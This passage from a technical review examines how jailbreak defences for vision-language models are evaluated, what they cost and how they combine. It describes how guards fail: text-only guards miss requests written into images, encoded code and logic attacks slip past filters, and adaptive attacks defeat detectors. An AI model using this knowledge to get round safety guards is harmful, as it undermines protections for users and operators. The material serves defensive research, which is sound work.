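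Both differences would make sense if Liang and colleagues had replaced CIDER's encoders with each target model's own. They don't say whether they did, and differences in sampling or hardware could also have contributed. If they did replace the encoders, they tested a model-dependent version of CIDER, and its varying scores are weak evidence about the original.

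## How should each kind of defence be evaluated?

A detection rate depends on which attacks the researchers count. To evaluate JailGuard, Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on the target model. Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on every pair of perturbed image and harmful request, including those the target would have refused anyway. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is widest when the target already refuses most attacks.

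### Which attacks belong in the test?

JailGuard selected text jailbreaks by using an automatic judge to score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, keeping only the attacks whose answers scored 5, and then checking those by hand. DeepInception, a method that hides a request in nested stories, produced 300 prompts, of which only two passed both checks. JailGuard's accuracy on that method can therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

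Suppose 100 attacks reach a target model that refuses 90 of them without an added defence. One hypothetical detector relies on the target's refusals, and another examines only the input.

| Detector | Flags among the 90 that fail | Flags among the 10 that work | Detection rate, all attacks | Detection rate, working attacks | Attacks that still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-based | 85 | 2 | 87% | 20% | 8 |
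| Input-based | 50 | 9 | 59% | 90% | 1 |

The refusal-based detector looks better when every attack counts, yet it lets through eight times as many working attacks.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* measures how many attacks both work and escape detection by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks missed. This product can rank detectors in the wrong order. In the example, it gives 10% × 13% = 1.3% for the refusal-based detector and 10% × 41% = 4.1% for the input-based one, but the true figures are 8% and 1%.

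Counting only working attacks has a drawback too, because each target then has its own test set. On RedTeam-2k, CIDER's detection rate over all attacks was the same for every target. Dividing the fall in each model's attack success rate by the original rate shows roughly what share of the working attacks it caught:

| Target | Attacks that worked without CIDER | Share of those that CIDER caught |
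|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.87% | 94% |
| InstructBLIP | 24.13% | 82% |
| Qwen-VL | 10.62% | 78% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 43.75% | 64% |

A model-independent detector can therefore appear to depend on the target simply because the researchers filtered the attacks. Filtering also leaves few attacks for well-aligned targets. Only 32 of the 800 ImgJP attacks (4%) worked on InstructBLIP.

Filtering the test set for successful attacks can still favour detectors that query the target again, such as JailGuard. An attack that works one time in five can pass the filter by succeeding once. JailGuard would then probably get refusals for most of its altered copies of the input, so the attack would be easy to detect. Running each attack several times before selecting it would reduce this effect.

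Failed attacks can still matter to an operator because they may help identify a user who keeps trying, and they may work on the model that replaces the current one. The most useful report would give four counts for each target: working attacks flagged, working attacks missed, failed attacks flagged and failed attacks missed. Readers could then calculate either detection rate and the remaining attack success rate.

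### How much of the refusing does the guard do?

A defended system can refuse an attack because the guard blocked it or because the target model refused it. In August 2026, *0%, 45%, or 99%* introduced a way to separate the two. When the guard flags an input, the system returns a fixed refusal and never calls the target, so no answer can count as both a block and a refusal by the target. The researchers counted blocks by searching for the exact wording of the fixed refusal. A judge model then counted the target's refusals among the remaining answers. The guard share is

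guard share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + target refusals)

The main comparison used WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each combination of model and setting used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The encoded attacks disguised the requests as code to complete or as problems in formal logic.

| What WildGuard received | Guard blocks | Target refusals | Guard share |
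|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in the image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The encoded attack | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

For example, WildGuard blocked 28 code attacks on InternVL3, and the model refused another 34, so the guard share was 28 / (28 + 34), or 45%. Attack success ranged from 25% to 48% when the guard received the encoded attack and was 1% when it received the plain request. The researchers chose this analysis after collecting the first data, but then registered their predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations.

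A count of total refusals can hide whether the guard or the model refused. When the images contained plainly worded requests, InternVL3 behind GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that reads images, refused all 100. Behind a text-only guard, it refused 91. The two systems look almost equally safe by this count, but GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the refusals in its system, while the text-only guard produced none, so all 91 refusals in that system came from InternVL3.

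Target refusals are harder to count than guard blocks. InternVL3 refused 75 of the image requests without a guard and 91 with a guard that blocked nothing. Such a guard should not change the number of refusals, so the difference must come from how or when the researchers counted them. This discrepancy can't affect a guard share of 0%, but it is a reason not to read much into the difference between 41% and 45%.

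The same calculation would work for any detector that answers flagged inputs with a fixed refusal, including CIDER, HiddenDetect and a version of JailGuard that blocks what it flags. It doesn't work for ECSO or JailDAM-D, because both rely on the target model for the final refusal.

### The same request as text and as an image

The 0% share comes from a test that changed only whether the requests appeared as text or in an image. The researchers first sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests as text. They then wrote the same words on a blank canvas and replaced the text prompt with an instruction to answer the question in the image.

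| Guard | Blocked as text | Blocked as an image |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (reads images) | 99 | 99 |

In a further test with 200 harmless requests, the text-only guards again blocked nothing when the words were in the image. In total, they allowed all 300 inputs, which ranged from openly harmful to ordinary.

A text-only evaluation would have given WildGuard a perfect score. A test of an input-side detector should therefore send the same requests through every input channel the protected system accepts, and include photographs as well as images of text.

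### When the test reveals the plain request

The 99% share can't occur in deployment, because an attacker sends only the encoded version and the operator has no plain copy to give the guard. A research benchmark usually includes both versions, since a judge needs the plain request to decide whether an answer is harmful. A testing program can easily pass the plain request to the defence by mistake.

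This mistake inflated the results for ECSO, which has the target judge its own first answer and, if necessary, answer again from a caption. The attacks were encoded text with an unrelated image attached, since ECSO does nothing without an image. The first call to the target always contained the attack as sent, but in the three later calls (for the verdict, the caption and the final answer) the program inserted the plain version of the user's request instead of the encoded one.

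On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attaching the image, which activates ECSO, appeared to cut the success rate of code attacks from 68% to 5%. This reduction of 63 percentage points was ECSO's largest measured benefit. When ECSO received only the encoded attack, the reduction was 3 points, and 11 points in a later repeat. Neither was statistically significant. Giving ECSO the plain request inflated the benefit by 18 to 60 points in six of seven combinations of hosted model and attack. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with formal logic, where the benefit was about the same either way.

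To find out which call was responsible, the researchers gave the plain request to one call at a time. Changing the verdict or the caption made no significant difference, although they had expected the verdict to matter most. With code attacks, giving the plain request to the final call alone lowered attack success by 18 points on InternVL3 and 26 on Pixtral. This happened because the target was now answering a plain harmful request, which its safety alignment had prepared it to refuse, and not because ECSO had become better at recognising attacks.

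The size of the error depends on how a defence uses the request. On the two open models, the error added 24 to 47 points to WildGuard's apparent benefit and 12 to 36 to ECSO's. It added nothing for SemanticSmooth, which generates its candidate answers from paraphrases of the encoded attack and uses the request only to choose among those answers.

With the correct input, WildGuard still lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points compared with no defence. ECSO's effect ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and none of these changes was significant. These results are consistent with ECSO's success on typographic images, where the caption can recover a harmful request, because here the image was unrelated to the request and the text remained encoded.

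The researchers also checked the published code of four other evaluation tools and of MM-SafetyBench, which stores the two versions side by side without marking which one the attacker sends. They found no other published result inflated by this mistake, and CIDER's code keeps the two versions in separate, documented fields. Authors can rule out the problem by stating exactly what text each part of a defence received.

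### Why guard share doesn't measure harm prevented

A guard gets credit for every input it blocks, including those that the target would have refused. Comparing guard share with attack success before and after adding the guard shows how far apart the two measures can be:

| Target | Guard | Request sent as | Guard share | Attack success without guard | Attack success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
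| InternVL3 | Llama Guard 3 | Text | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| InternVL3 | GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Pixtral | GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Pixtral | WildGuard | Image | 0% | 60% | 59% |

GuardReasoner-VL produced almost all the refusals on both targets. It lowered attack success by 58 points on Pixtral but only 8 on InternVL3, which already resisted most of the attacks. Llama Guard 3 produced 84% of the refusals for InternVL3 on text but did not lower attack success.

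A guard with a low share can still be useful. Suppose a target refuses 90 of 100 attacks, and the guard blocks exactly the other 10. Its share is only 10%, but it lowers attack success from 10% to zero.

Guard share is most useful for predicting what would happen if the target changed. A system with a share of 0% relies entirely on the target's refusals, so replacing InternVL3 with Pixtral behind the same text-only guard would expose it to most of these attacks. To measure what the guard adds with the current target, researchers need to run the same attacks without the guard.

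### What a fair comparison needs

**Each target and channel needs its own baseline.** Pixtral answered 45% of the harmful requests sent as text and 60% of those sent as images, so a single baseline would misstate a defence's benefit on both channels. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports the channels separately for Qwen3-VL-8B. On its first benchmark, attack success without a defence was 57.65% through images, 53.08% through text and 58.53% through both. The paper's defence lowered these rates by 32, 29 and 31 percentage points.

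Evaluations also need to report results separately for each target model. Jia and colleagues combined results from three models and four attacks to compare 13 defences, and found that protection varied greatly. Combined results are enough to rank defences, but they don't show whether a defence worked only on the best-aligned model.

**Researchers should test defences on models whose alignment they have measured.** In the guard share study, InternVL3 with no defence refused 96 of 100 plain harmful requests sent as text, while Pixtral refused 14. Testing JailGuard or HiddenDetect on both models would help show how much the defence depends on alignment, though the models also differ in other ways.

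A model-independent detector can serve as a control in such tests, because its score should stay the same when the target model changes. In the manifold trajectory study, CIDER's AUROC was identical with LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL on all three attack collections, but JailDAM's average fell from 0.627 to 0.593. JailDAM updates its memory during use, so a different order of inputs might explain the change. Otherwise, some other test condition probably differed between the two targets.

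**Unseen attack types.** *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on images from one perturbation method, PGD, and tests it on four others without retraining. Detection remained strong, but all five methods alter an existing image to mislead a model. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the detector would catch typographic images or photographs of harmful activities. CIDER's test on ImgJP has the same limit. A stricter test would exclude a whole family of attacks from development and then test on it.

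Defences should be tested on several kinds of harmless input, because false positive rates can vary even more than detection rates. When requests arrived as text, GuardReasoner-VL blocked 14% of ordinary harmless ones and 76% of harmless ones chosen because models tend to refuse them. Similarly, JailDAM scored high on familiar inputs, but its scores fell when Hua and colleagues added medical images.

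The manifold trajectory study tested detectors on harmless image inputs that resemble unsafe requests. The researchers had set the detectors' thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on more ordinary inputs.

| Detector | False positives with LLaVA-1.6 | False positives with Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| JailDAM | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 23.4% | 11.5% |
| JailGuard | 44.5% | 23.6% |

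CIDER's rate is among the lowest, but it flagged few inputs of any kind. Only 12.9% of the inputs it flagged with LLaVA were attacks. If the test contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, CIDER caught about 2% of the attacks. The attacks came from MM-SafetyBench, which contains no optimised perturbations.

Harmless and harmful inputs should also be presented in the same form. While preparing *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues at first left the text of harmless requests in both the prompt and the image, but put harmful requests only in the image. A text-only guard blocked 74% of these harmless inputs, but none after the researchers removed the text from the prompt. The 74% would have looked like a false positive rate for images, when the guard was actually reacting to the prompt.

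Filtering the test images can make false alarms seem rare. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, which studies attacks that trigger false alarms, starts only with images that the guard already accepts. The false positive rate on unaltered images is therefore at most 0.4%. This is a sensible baseline for measuring how many false alarms the attack adds, but not an estimate of how often guards flag ordinary images.

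Researchers should choose a detector's threshold on one set of inputs and report results on another, which JailGuard did not do. The manifold trajectory study did this in its text experiments, using 200 harmless prompts to set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate and then testing on a separate set. HiddenDetect's false positive rate on Llama 2 was still 9%. Since even a properly chosen threshold can miss its intended rate, researchers should also report the rate they observed.

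The threshold should also stay the same across benchmarks, as it does in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. Operators can't adjust it for each attack because they don't know which attack is coming. Recalibrating a model-dependent detector for a new target is reasonable if researchers do it before the test and report the data it required.

Defences should be compared using the same attack effort and the same judge. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that studies differ in what attackers know, how many queries they may make and which attacks the researchers select. It records a budget for every attack, such as five versions of each request for three methods that append optimised text. The budget matters most for measures like the best-of-suite rate.

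The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate by more than many defences do. In the guard share study, one judge model classified 83% of a set of stored answers as harmful and another classified 68%. ECSO's results improved under all four judges when it received the plain request and an image, but the absolute rates differed between judges by a factor of two to four. Rates from papers that use different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

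Repeating tests also matters, because a difference of a few points between two defences could easily disappear in a second run. When the researchers reran 18 combinations on other days, attack success changed by up to 10 points, with a median change of 2.

### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these tests use attacks that were not adapted to the detector. An attacker may know how the detector works and search for inputs that it misses, so a fair evaluation needs attacks adapted to each defence. In the manifold trajectory study, such attacks drove HiddenDetect's detection rate close to zero on two text models. The study's own detector still caught 76% and 85% of the attacks adapted to it, but the same team designed the detector and the attacks, and another team might find stronger ones.

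The study didn't run a comparable test on CIDER or JailDAM, and Xu and colleagues didn't include one when they introduced CIDER. JailGuard's designers tried only a small text attack that targeted one part of their method, and the guard share study tested no adapted attacks. Researchers have tested input-side detectors less severely than HiddenDetect, so HiddenDetect's known weakness is not evidence that input-side detectors are more robust.

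An older detector gives some reason to doubt that CIDER would withstand an attacker who knows how it works. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) describes a method that reduces the noise in an image and checks whether a classifier's label changes. CIDER also compares an image before and after denoising, but it measures the image's similarity to a prompt. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the 2017 method succeeded 67% of the time. The paper presents this as progress because similar attacks had defeated other detectors on almost every image. Digit classifiers are far simpler than vision-language models, so the 67% figure can't be applied to CIDER.

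An adapted attack must escape the detector and still get a harmful answer. An ordinary photograph may easily escape CIDER, but that is not a failure if the target refuses the accompanying request. For a model-independent detector, researchers can measure escapes once, then test the same inputs on every target to see which produce harmful answers. For a model-dependent detector, they have to repeat both measurements on each target, and the attacker may need to adapt the attack each time.

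## What does each defence cost, and can the two kinds be combined?

A defence can require access to the target model, add delay, and refuse harmless requests. CIDER and guard models need no access to the target. Detectors that use the target's hidden states do need access, but can add very little delay. Combining two defences can stop more attacks, but the gain depends on whether they miss the same attacks.

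### Access to the target model

| Defence | What it needs from the target | Work when the target changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER, JailDAM, guard models | Nothing | None |
| ECSO | Two to four answers per request | None |
| JailGuard | Answers to about eight altered copies | Retune the alterations and thresholds |
| FlowGuard | Probabilities for the first output token | Refit the detector |
| HiddenDetect, contrastive scoring | Hidden states | Choose layers and recalibrate |
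| GradSafe | Gradients | Choose parameters again |

A customer who rents a model through an interface can use the first three rows. FlowGuard, by Yeon and colleagues, needs slightly more. It runs the target three times, with the text alone, with the image and a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and with both. Each time, it records the probabilities of the possible first tokens. It then measures how far the joint prediction departs from each of the others, how well those two agree, and whether combining the inputs makes the model more certain:

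S = (H(text) + H(image)) / 2 − H(both)

H is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its prediction over many tokens. If the entropies are 2 bits for the text, 3 for the image and 1.5 for the two together, S is 1. If the joint entropy is 3.2 instead, S is −0.7, which suggests that the text and image conflict. An anomaly detector trained on harmless inputs flags unusual combinations of the four measurements.

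Some commercial interfaces return probabilities only for the most likely tokens. Using these partial probabilities from GPT-4.1-mini, FlowGuard held the average attack success rate to 10.4%. FlowGuard is model-dependent, and its signal may come partly from alignment, because a model's first token often begins a refusal.

### Delay

Xu and colleagues timed CIDER and JailGuard on single requests with answers of up to 300 tokens:

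| Target | No defence | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 6.02 s | 7.04 s | 48.48 s |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.39 s | 7.41 s | 53.21 s |
| GPT-4V | 7.55 s | 8.57 s | 61.04 s |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.00 s | 38.02 s | 313.78 s |

CIDER added 1.02 seconds whichever model it protected, and the delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer. JailGuard took eight to nine times as long as the undefended model because the model has to answer every altered copy of the input. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the computation.

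CIDER was much slower when Yeon and colleagues compared several defences on the same hardware. Excluding the time the target takes to answer, CIDER took 8.5 seconds, MirrorCheck 4.5, Llama Guard 4 2.3 and FlowGuard 1.3. Liang and colleagues timed CIDER at 0.75 to 1.38 seconds, which is closer to the original figure. Differences in hardware or the denoiser's implementation could explain the gap, so an operator can't assume CIDER is faster than a guard model.

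A guard model requires a full run of a second model. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that serving a large guard alongside the target raised serving costs to as much as 2.7 times those of the target alone. Earlier detectors that use the target's internal signals added 4% to 18%. Contrastive scoring (Hua and colleagues) should also add little computation, since it needs only a hidden state that the target already computes, and it can stop an attack before the target generates any output. GradSafe needs more computation than the other detectors of this kind because computing gradients requires an extra backward pass through the model.

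### Harm to ordinary use

Xu and colleagues found that CIDER's 30% loss on MM-Vet was mostly in recognition, knowledge and writing, with little effect on reading text, spatial questions and maths. Passing on the denoised image instead of refusing restored nearly all of the usefulness but greatly weakened the protection. The loss therefore came from refusing harmless requests, not from degrading their images.

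Yeon and colleagues measured accuracy on three kinds of harmless input:

| Defence | VQAv2 (ordinary questions) | VizWiz (poor-quality photographs) | MOSSBench (harmless requests that look sensitive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 56.2% | 82.1% |
| CIDER | 74.5% | 35.2% | 76.8% |
| MirrorCheck | 75.1% | 38.1% | 77.5% |
| ECSO | 76.5% | 51.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 78.9% | 55.1% | 74.8% |
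| FlowGuard | 77.1% | 53.8% | 79.5% |

CIDER and MirrorCheck did worst on VizWiz. Both compare an image with a cleaned or redrawn version, and cleaning or redrawing can change a blurred photograph a lot. Llama Guard 4 handled poor photographs well but lost the most on MOSSBench. In the five-guard study, some text-only guards had a similar weakness and blocked many harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

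Yeon and colleagues also report that CIDER lowered the success rate of FigStep's typographic images from 84% to 15.6%, although its design gives little reason to expect it to work on images of text. If this implementation tends to flag any unusual image, that would explain both the protection and the losses on VizWiz.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose detector A misses 20 of 100 attacks and detector B misses 30. Each also flags 50 of 1,000 harmless inputs. If the system refuses whatever either detector flags, an attack gets through only when both miss it:

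combined detection rate = 1 − P(both miss)

| Overlap between their errors | Attacks both miss | Combined detection rate | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| What chance would produce | 6 | 94% | 97.5 |
| Partial (12 misses and 20 false alarms in common) | 12 | 88% | 80 |
| Complete | 20 | 80% | 50 |

Two detectors' misses and false alarms needn't overlap to the same extent. In the worst case, detector B misses everything that detector A misses but raises false alarms on different inputs. The system then detects no more attacks than A alone and refuses twice as many harmless inputs. To keep the combined false positive rate at 5% when false alarms are independent, each detector would need a rate of about 2.5%. This would require stricter thresholds, so each would catch fewer attacks.

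If B depends on the target's refusals, it may add little protection even when the combined detection rate is high. Of the 20 attacks that A misses, suppose the target would refuse 12 and answer 8. B catches 14 of the 20, its usual 70%, but 11 of those would have failed anyway and only 3 would have worked. The combined detection rate is 94%, the same as with independent errors, but the number of harmful answers falls only from 8 to 5. If B had caught 70% of the working attacks, the number would have fallen to 2.4. Weng and colleagues' results for JailGuard on LLaVA-1.5 fit this pattern, because most of the attacks it flagged would have failed without it.

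An operator can instead refuse only inputs that both detectors flag. If the detectors' errors are independent, false alarms fall to 2.5 per 1,000 harmless inputs, but the detection rate also falls, to 56%.

This choice also affects the delay. On LLaVA, JailGuard adds about 47 seconds. Suppose CIDER runs first and flags 5% of harmless requests. If JailGuard then checks everything CIDER passes, a harmless request takes about 45 seconds longer on average. If JailGuard checks only what CIDER flags, the average added delay is about 3.4 seconds. The first arrangement catches more attacks but is much slower, because nearly all harmless requests go through both detectors.

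### GuardAlign: an independent filter and a dependent instruction

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, combine an image filter that doesn't use the target with a safety instruction that works only if the target follows it. The filter divides the image into patches and uses CLIP to compare them with phrases that describe unsafe content. It matches patches to phrases by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to pair up two weighted sets. The cost of pairing patch m with phrase n is

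C(m, n) = 1 − cos(patch m, phrase n)

A low total cost means a patch closely resembles the unsafe phrases. GuardAlign blanks out patches whose total cost is at most 0.42 and passes the rest of the image to the target model.

GuardAlign then adds a safety prefix, beginning "As an AI assistant", to the user's request. Such prefixes can wear off during an answer, so that a model refuses at first, then writes "However" and complies. To prevent this, GuardAlign increases the attention that the request's tokens give to the prefix in the target's middle layers:

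new attention score = old score × (1 + γM)

M is zero for tokens outside the prefix, and γ sets the strength of the boost for those inside it. In a made-up example, two tokens both have a score of 1, so each receives half of the attention. If γM is 0.5 for the one in the prefix, its score rises to 1.5 and its share of the attention rises to about 62%.

On SPA-VL, a collection of harmful requests with images, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 46.0% of the time with no defence, 32.1% with only the strengthened prefix and 10.3% with both the prefix and the filter. The filter therefore accounted for much of the reduction, though Zhu and colleagues report no test of the filter alone. Their abstract cites a reduction of up to 39%, which matches the comparison with ETA, a rival defence that left 17.0% of answers unsafe. Compared with no defence, the reduction is 78%.

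The filter blanks out the same patches whichever model is behind it, but the combined protection still varied with the target:

| Target | Unsafe answers, no defence | Unsafe answers, GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.8% | 12.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0% | 10.3% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.6% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 7.2% | 1.3% |

GuardAlign helped all four models, but the ones that were least safe at the start remained the least safe.

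The defence added only five minutes to the 37-minute SPA-VL test on LLaVA, whereas the test took two and a half hours with ETA. Accuracy on VQAv2 rose slightly, from 78.5% to 79.2%. However, changing the attention scores requires access to the target model's internals, so a customer using a rented model could apply only the filter and the prefix.

### DAVSP with ECSO: two defences that rely on the target

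DAVSP, by Zhang and colleagues, shrinks each image and surrounds it with a border of trained pixels 30 wide. To train the border, they first computed a "harmfulness vector", v, in much the same way as the refusal direction, from harmful requests that the target refused and harmless ones. They then adjusted the border's pixels so that

s(x) = v · h(x)

would be high for harmful inputs and low for harmless ones, where h(x) is the hidden state of the last input token. At run time, DAVSP also adds a written safety prompt.

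DAVSP is alignment-dependent because it strengthens a signal taken from the target's own refusals. It needs access to the target's internals only to train the image border. A border trained on LLaVA-1.5-13B also worked on other models, though most of the benefit there came from the written prompt used with it. On Qwen2-VL, the prompt alone raised resistance to FigStep from 73.6% to 96.8%, and adding the border raised it to 98.0%.

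Zhang and colleagues combined DAVSP with ECSO in two ways. The adaptive version adds the border and prompt only if ECSO judges the first answer harmful, while the static version adds them to every image before ECSO starts. These are the results on LLaVA-1.5-13B:

| Defence | FigStep attacks resisted | MME score | LLaVA-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 1,798 | 69.8 |
| ECSO | 80.8% | 1,821 | 68.5 |
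| DAVSP | 84.2% | 1,602 | 63.6 |
| Adaptive combination | 86.8% | 1,822 | 68.3 |
| Static combination | 94.2% | 1,602 | 62.6 |

(The paper labels the last column MM-Vet, but two of its scores match the LLaVA-Bench results in the main comparison.)

The static version was safest but impaired ordinary use as much as DAVSP alone. The adaptive version avoided nearly all of that impairment because it did not add the border to most harmless requests, but it could help only when ECSO had classified the first answer as harmful.

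One might expect two defences that rely on the same model's sense of harm to fail together, but here they mostly didn't. Without a defence, 57% of the attacks worked. ECSO left 19.2% working and DAVSP 15.8%, about 34% and 28% of the original successes. If their failures were independent, the combination would leave

57% × 0.337 × 0.277 ≈ 5.3%

The static version left 5.8%. This is one model and one attack, so it doesn't show that the two would complement each other elsewhere.

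### When combinations help and when they mainly add refusals

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 single defences and 15 combinations, all of which change the target model or its input. They excluded separate detectors, so the study can't show what CIDER or a guard model would add to an alignment-dependent defence.

Long and colleagues found two ways in which defences work. Safety reminders and fine-tuning make a model readier to refuse everything, which they call a safety shift. Rewriting the request, for example by adding a caption of the image, helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The table gives the percentages of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered by LLaVA-1.5-7B:

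| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 98 | 14 | 97 |
| Examples of refusals and answers in the prompt | 15 | 97 | 37 | 95 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 20 | 95 | 50 | 88 |
| Examples and fine-tuning | 60 | 90 | 65 | 77 |
| Safety reminder | 12 | 96 | 32 | 96 |
| Caption | 9 | 98 | 21 | 98 |
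| Caption and reminder | 34 | 96 | 53 | 79 |
| Caption and reminder, image removed | 96 | 25 | 93 | 16 |

With examples and fine-tuning together, the model refused 60% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench. Two independent detectors with rates of 15% and 20% would together catch only 32%. The combination does better because both defences raise the same model's tendency to refuse rather than making separate decisions, so two changes that are too weak on their own may be enough together. The same effect can raise false refusals, and with both defences the model answered only 77% of harmless requests on MOSSBench.

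Long and colleagues recommend pairing a safety shift with a rewriting method for operators who want to balance safety and usefulness. Their MM-SafetyBench results support this. With a caption and a reminder together, the model refused far more harmful requests than with either alone and still answered 96% of the harmless ones. With the same pair, it answered only 79% of the harmless requests on MOSSBench, which are easier to mistake for harmful ones. Examples with fine-tuning led it to answer almost as many of those and refuse more of the harmful requests. Removing the image made the model refuse almost everything.

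### PGuard: a guard inside the target

PGuard, from Alibaba, attaches a small trained classifier to the target and leaves the target's own parameters unchanged. At each token, it takes the hidden states from three layers and averages them, with weights that it recomputes for every token. One version also keeps running averages of earlier tokens, so that it can detect harm that builds up over a passage:

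mₜ = α hₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁

A larger α gives more weight to the current hidden state, hₜ. The classifier scores the request before the target answers, then scores the answer as the target generates it. Of the unsafe answers PGuard detected in tests on text, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of their length.

PGuard combines a guard's labelled training data with the target model's internal representation of the input. Lin and colleagues trained it on about 327,000 examples, and an operator has to choose layers and retrain it for each new target, even one from the same family. PGuard doesn't check for refusals, so it isn't alignment-dependent by design, though refusal training may still shape the hidden states it uses.

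With Qwen3.5-9B as the target, PGuard's average F1 on harmful requests with images was 0.741. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.474 and HiddenDetect scored 0.638, but HiddenDetect ran on the older LLaVA-1.6, which may explain part of its lower score. HiddenDetect still did better than PGuard on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. PGuard was also trained on data from SPA-VL, one of the eight test collections. PGuard's average rose to 0.802 with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it doesn't protect every target equally.

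PGuard delayed the first token by at most 3.6% and later tokens by at most 3.1%. Most of the engineering went into avoiding waits between the classifier and the target, which can take longer than the classifier's calculations.

Lin and colleagues also had a separate guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, review whatever PGuard flagged. In a test on text jailbreaks, precision rose from 95.2% to 98.3%, while recall stayed at 95.2%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 62 unsafe items in which false alarms fell from three to one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

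The cost saving is clearer. On ordinary instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215% of the answers, so the second guard could skip more than 99.7% of them. After the second guard's review, the system blocked only 0.056%. Recall can't improve in this arrangement because the second guard never receives the attacks that PGuard misses. To catch those, it would have to check everything PGuard passes, and the operator would again be paying to run a second model on almost every request.
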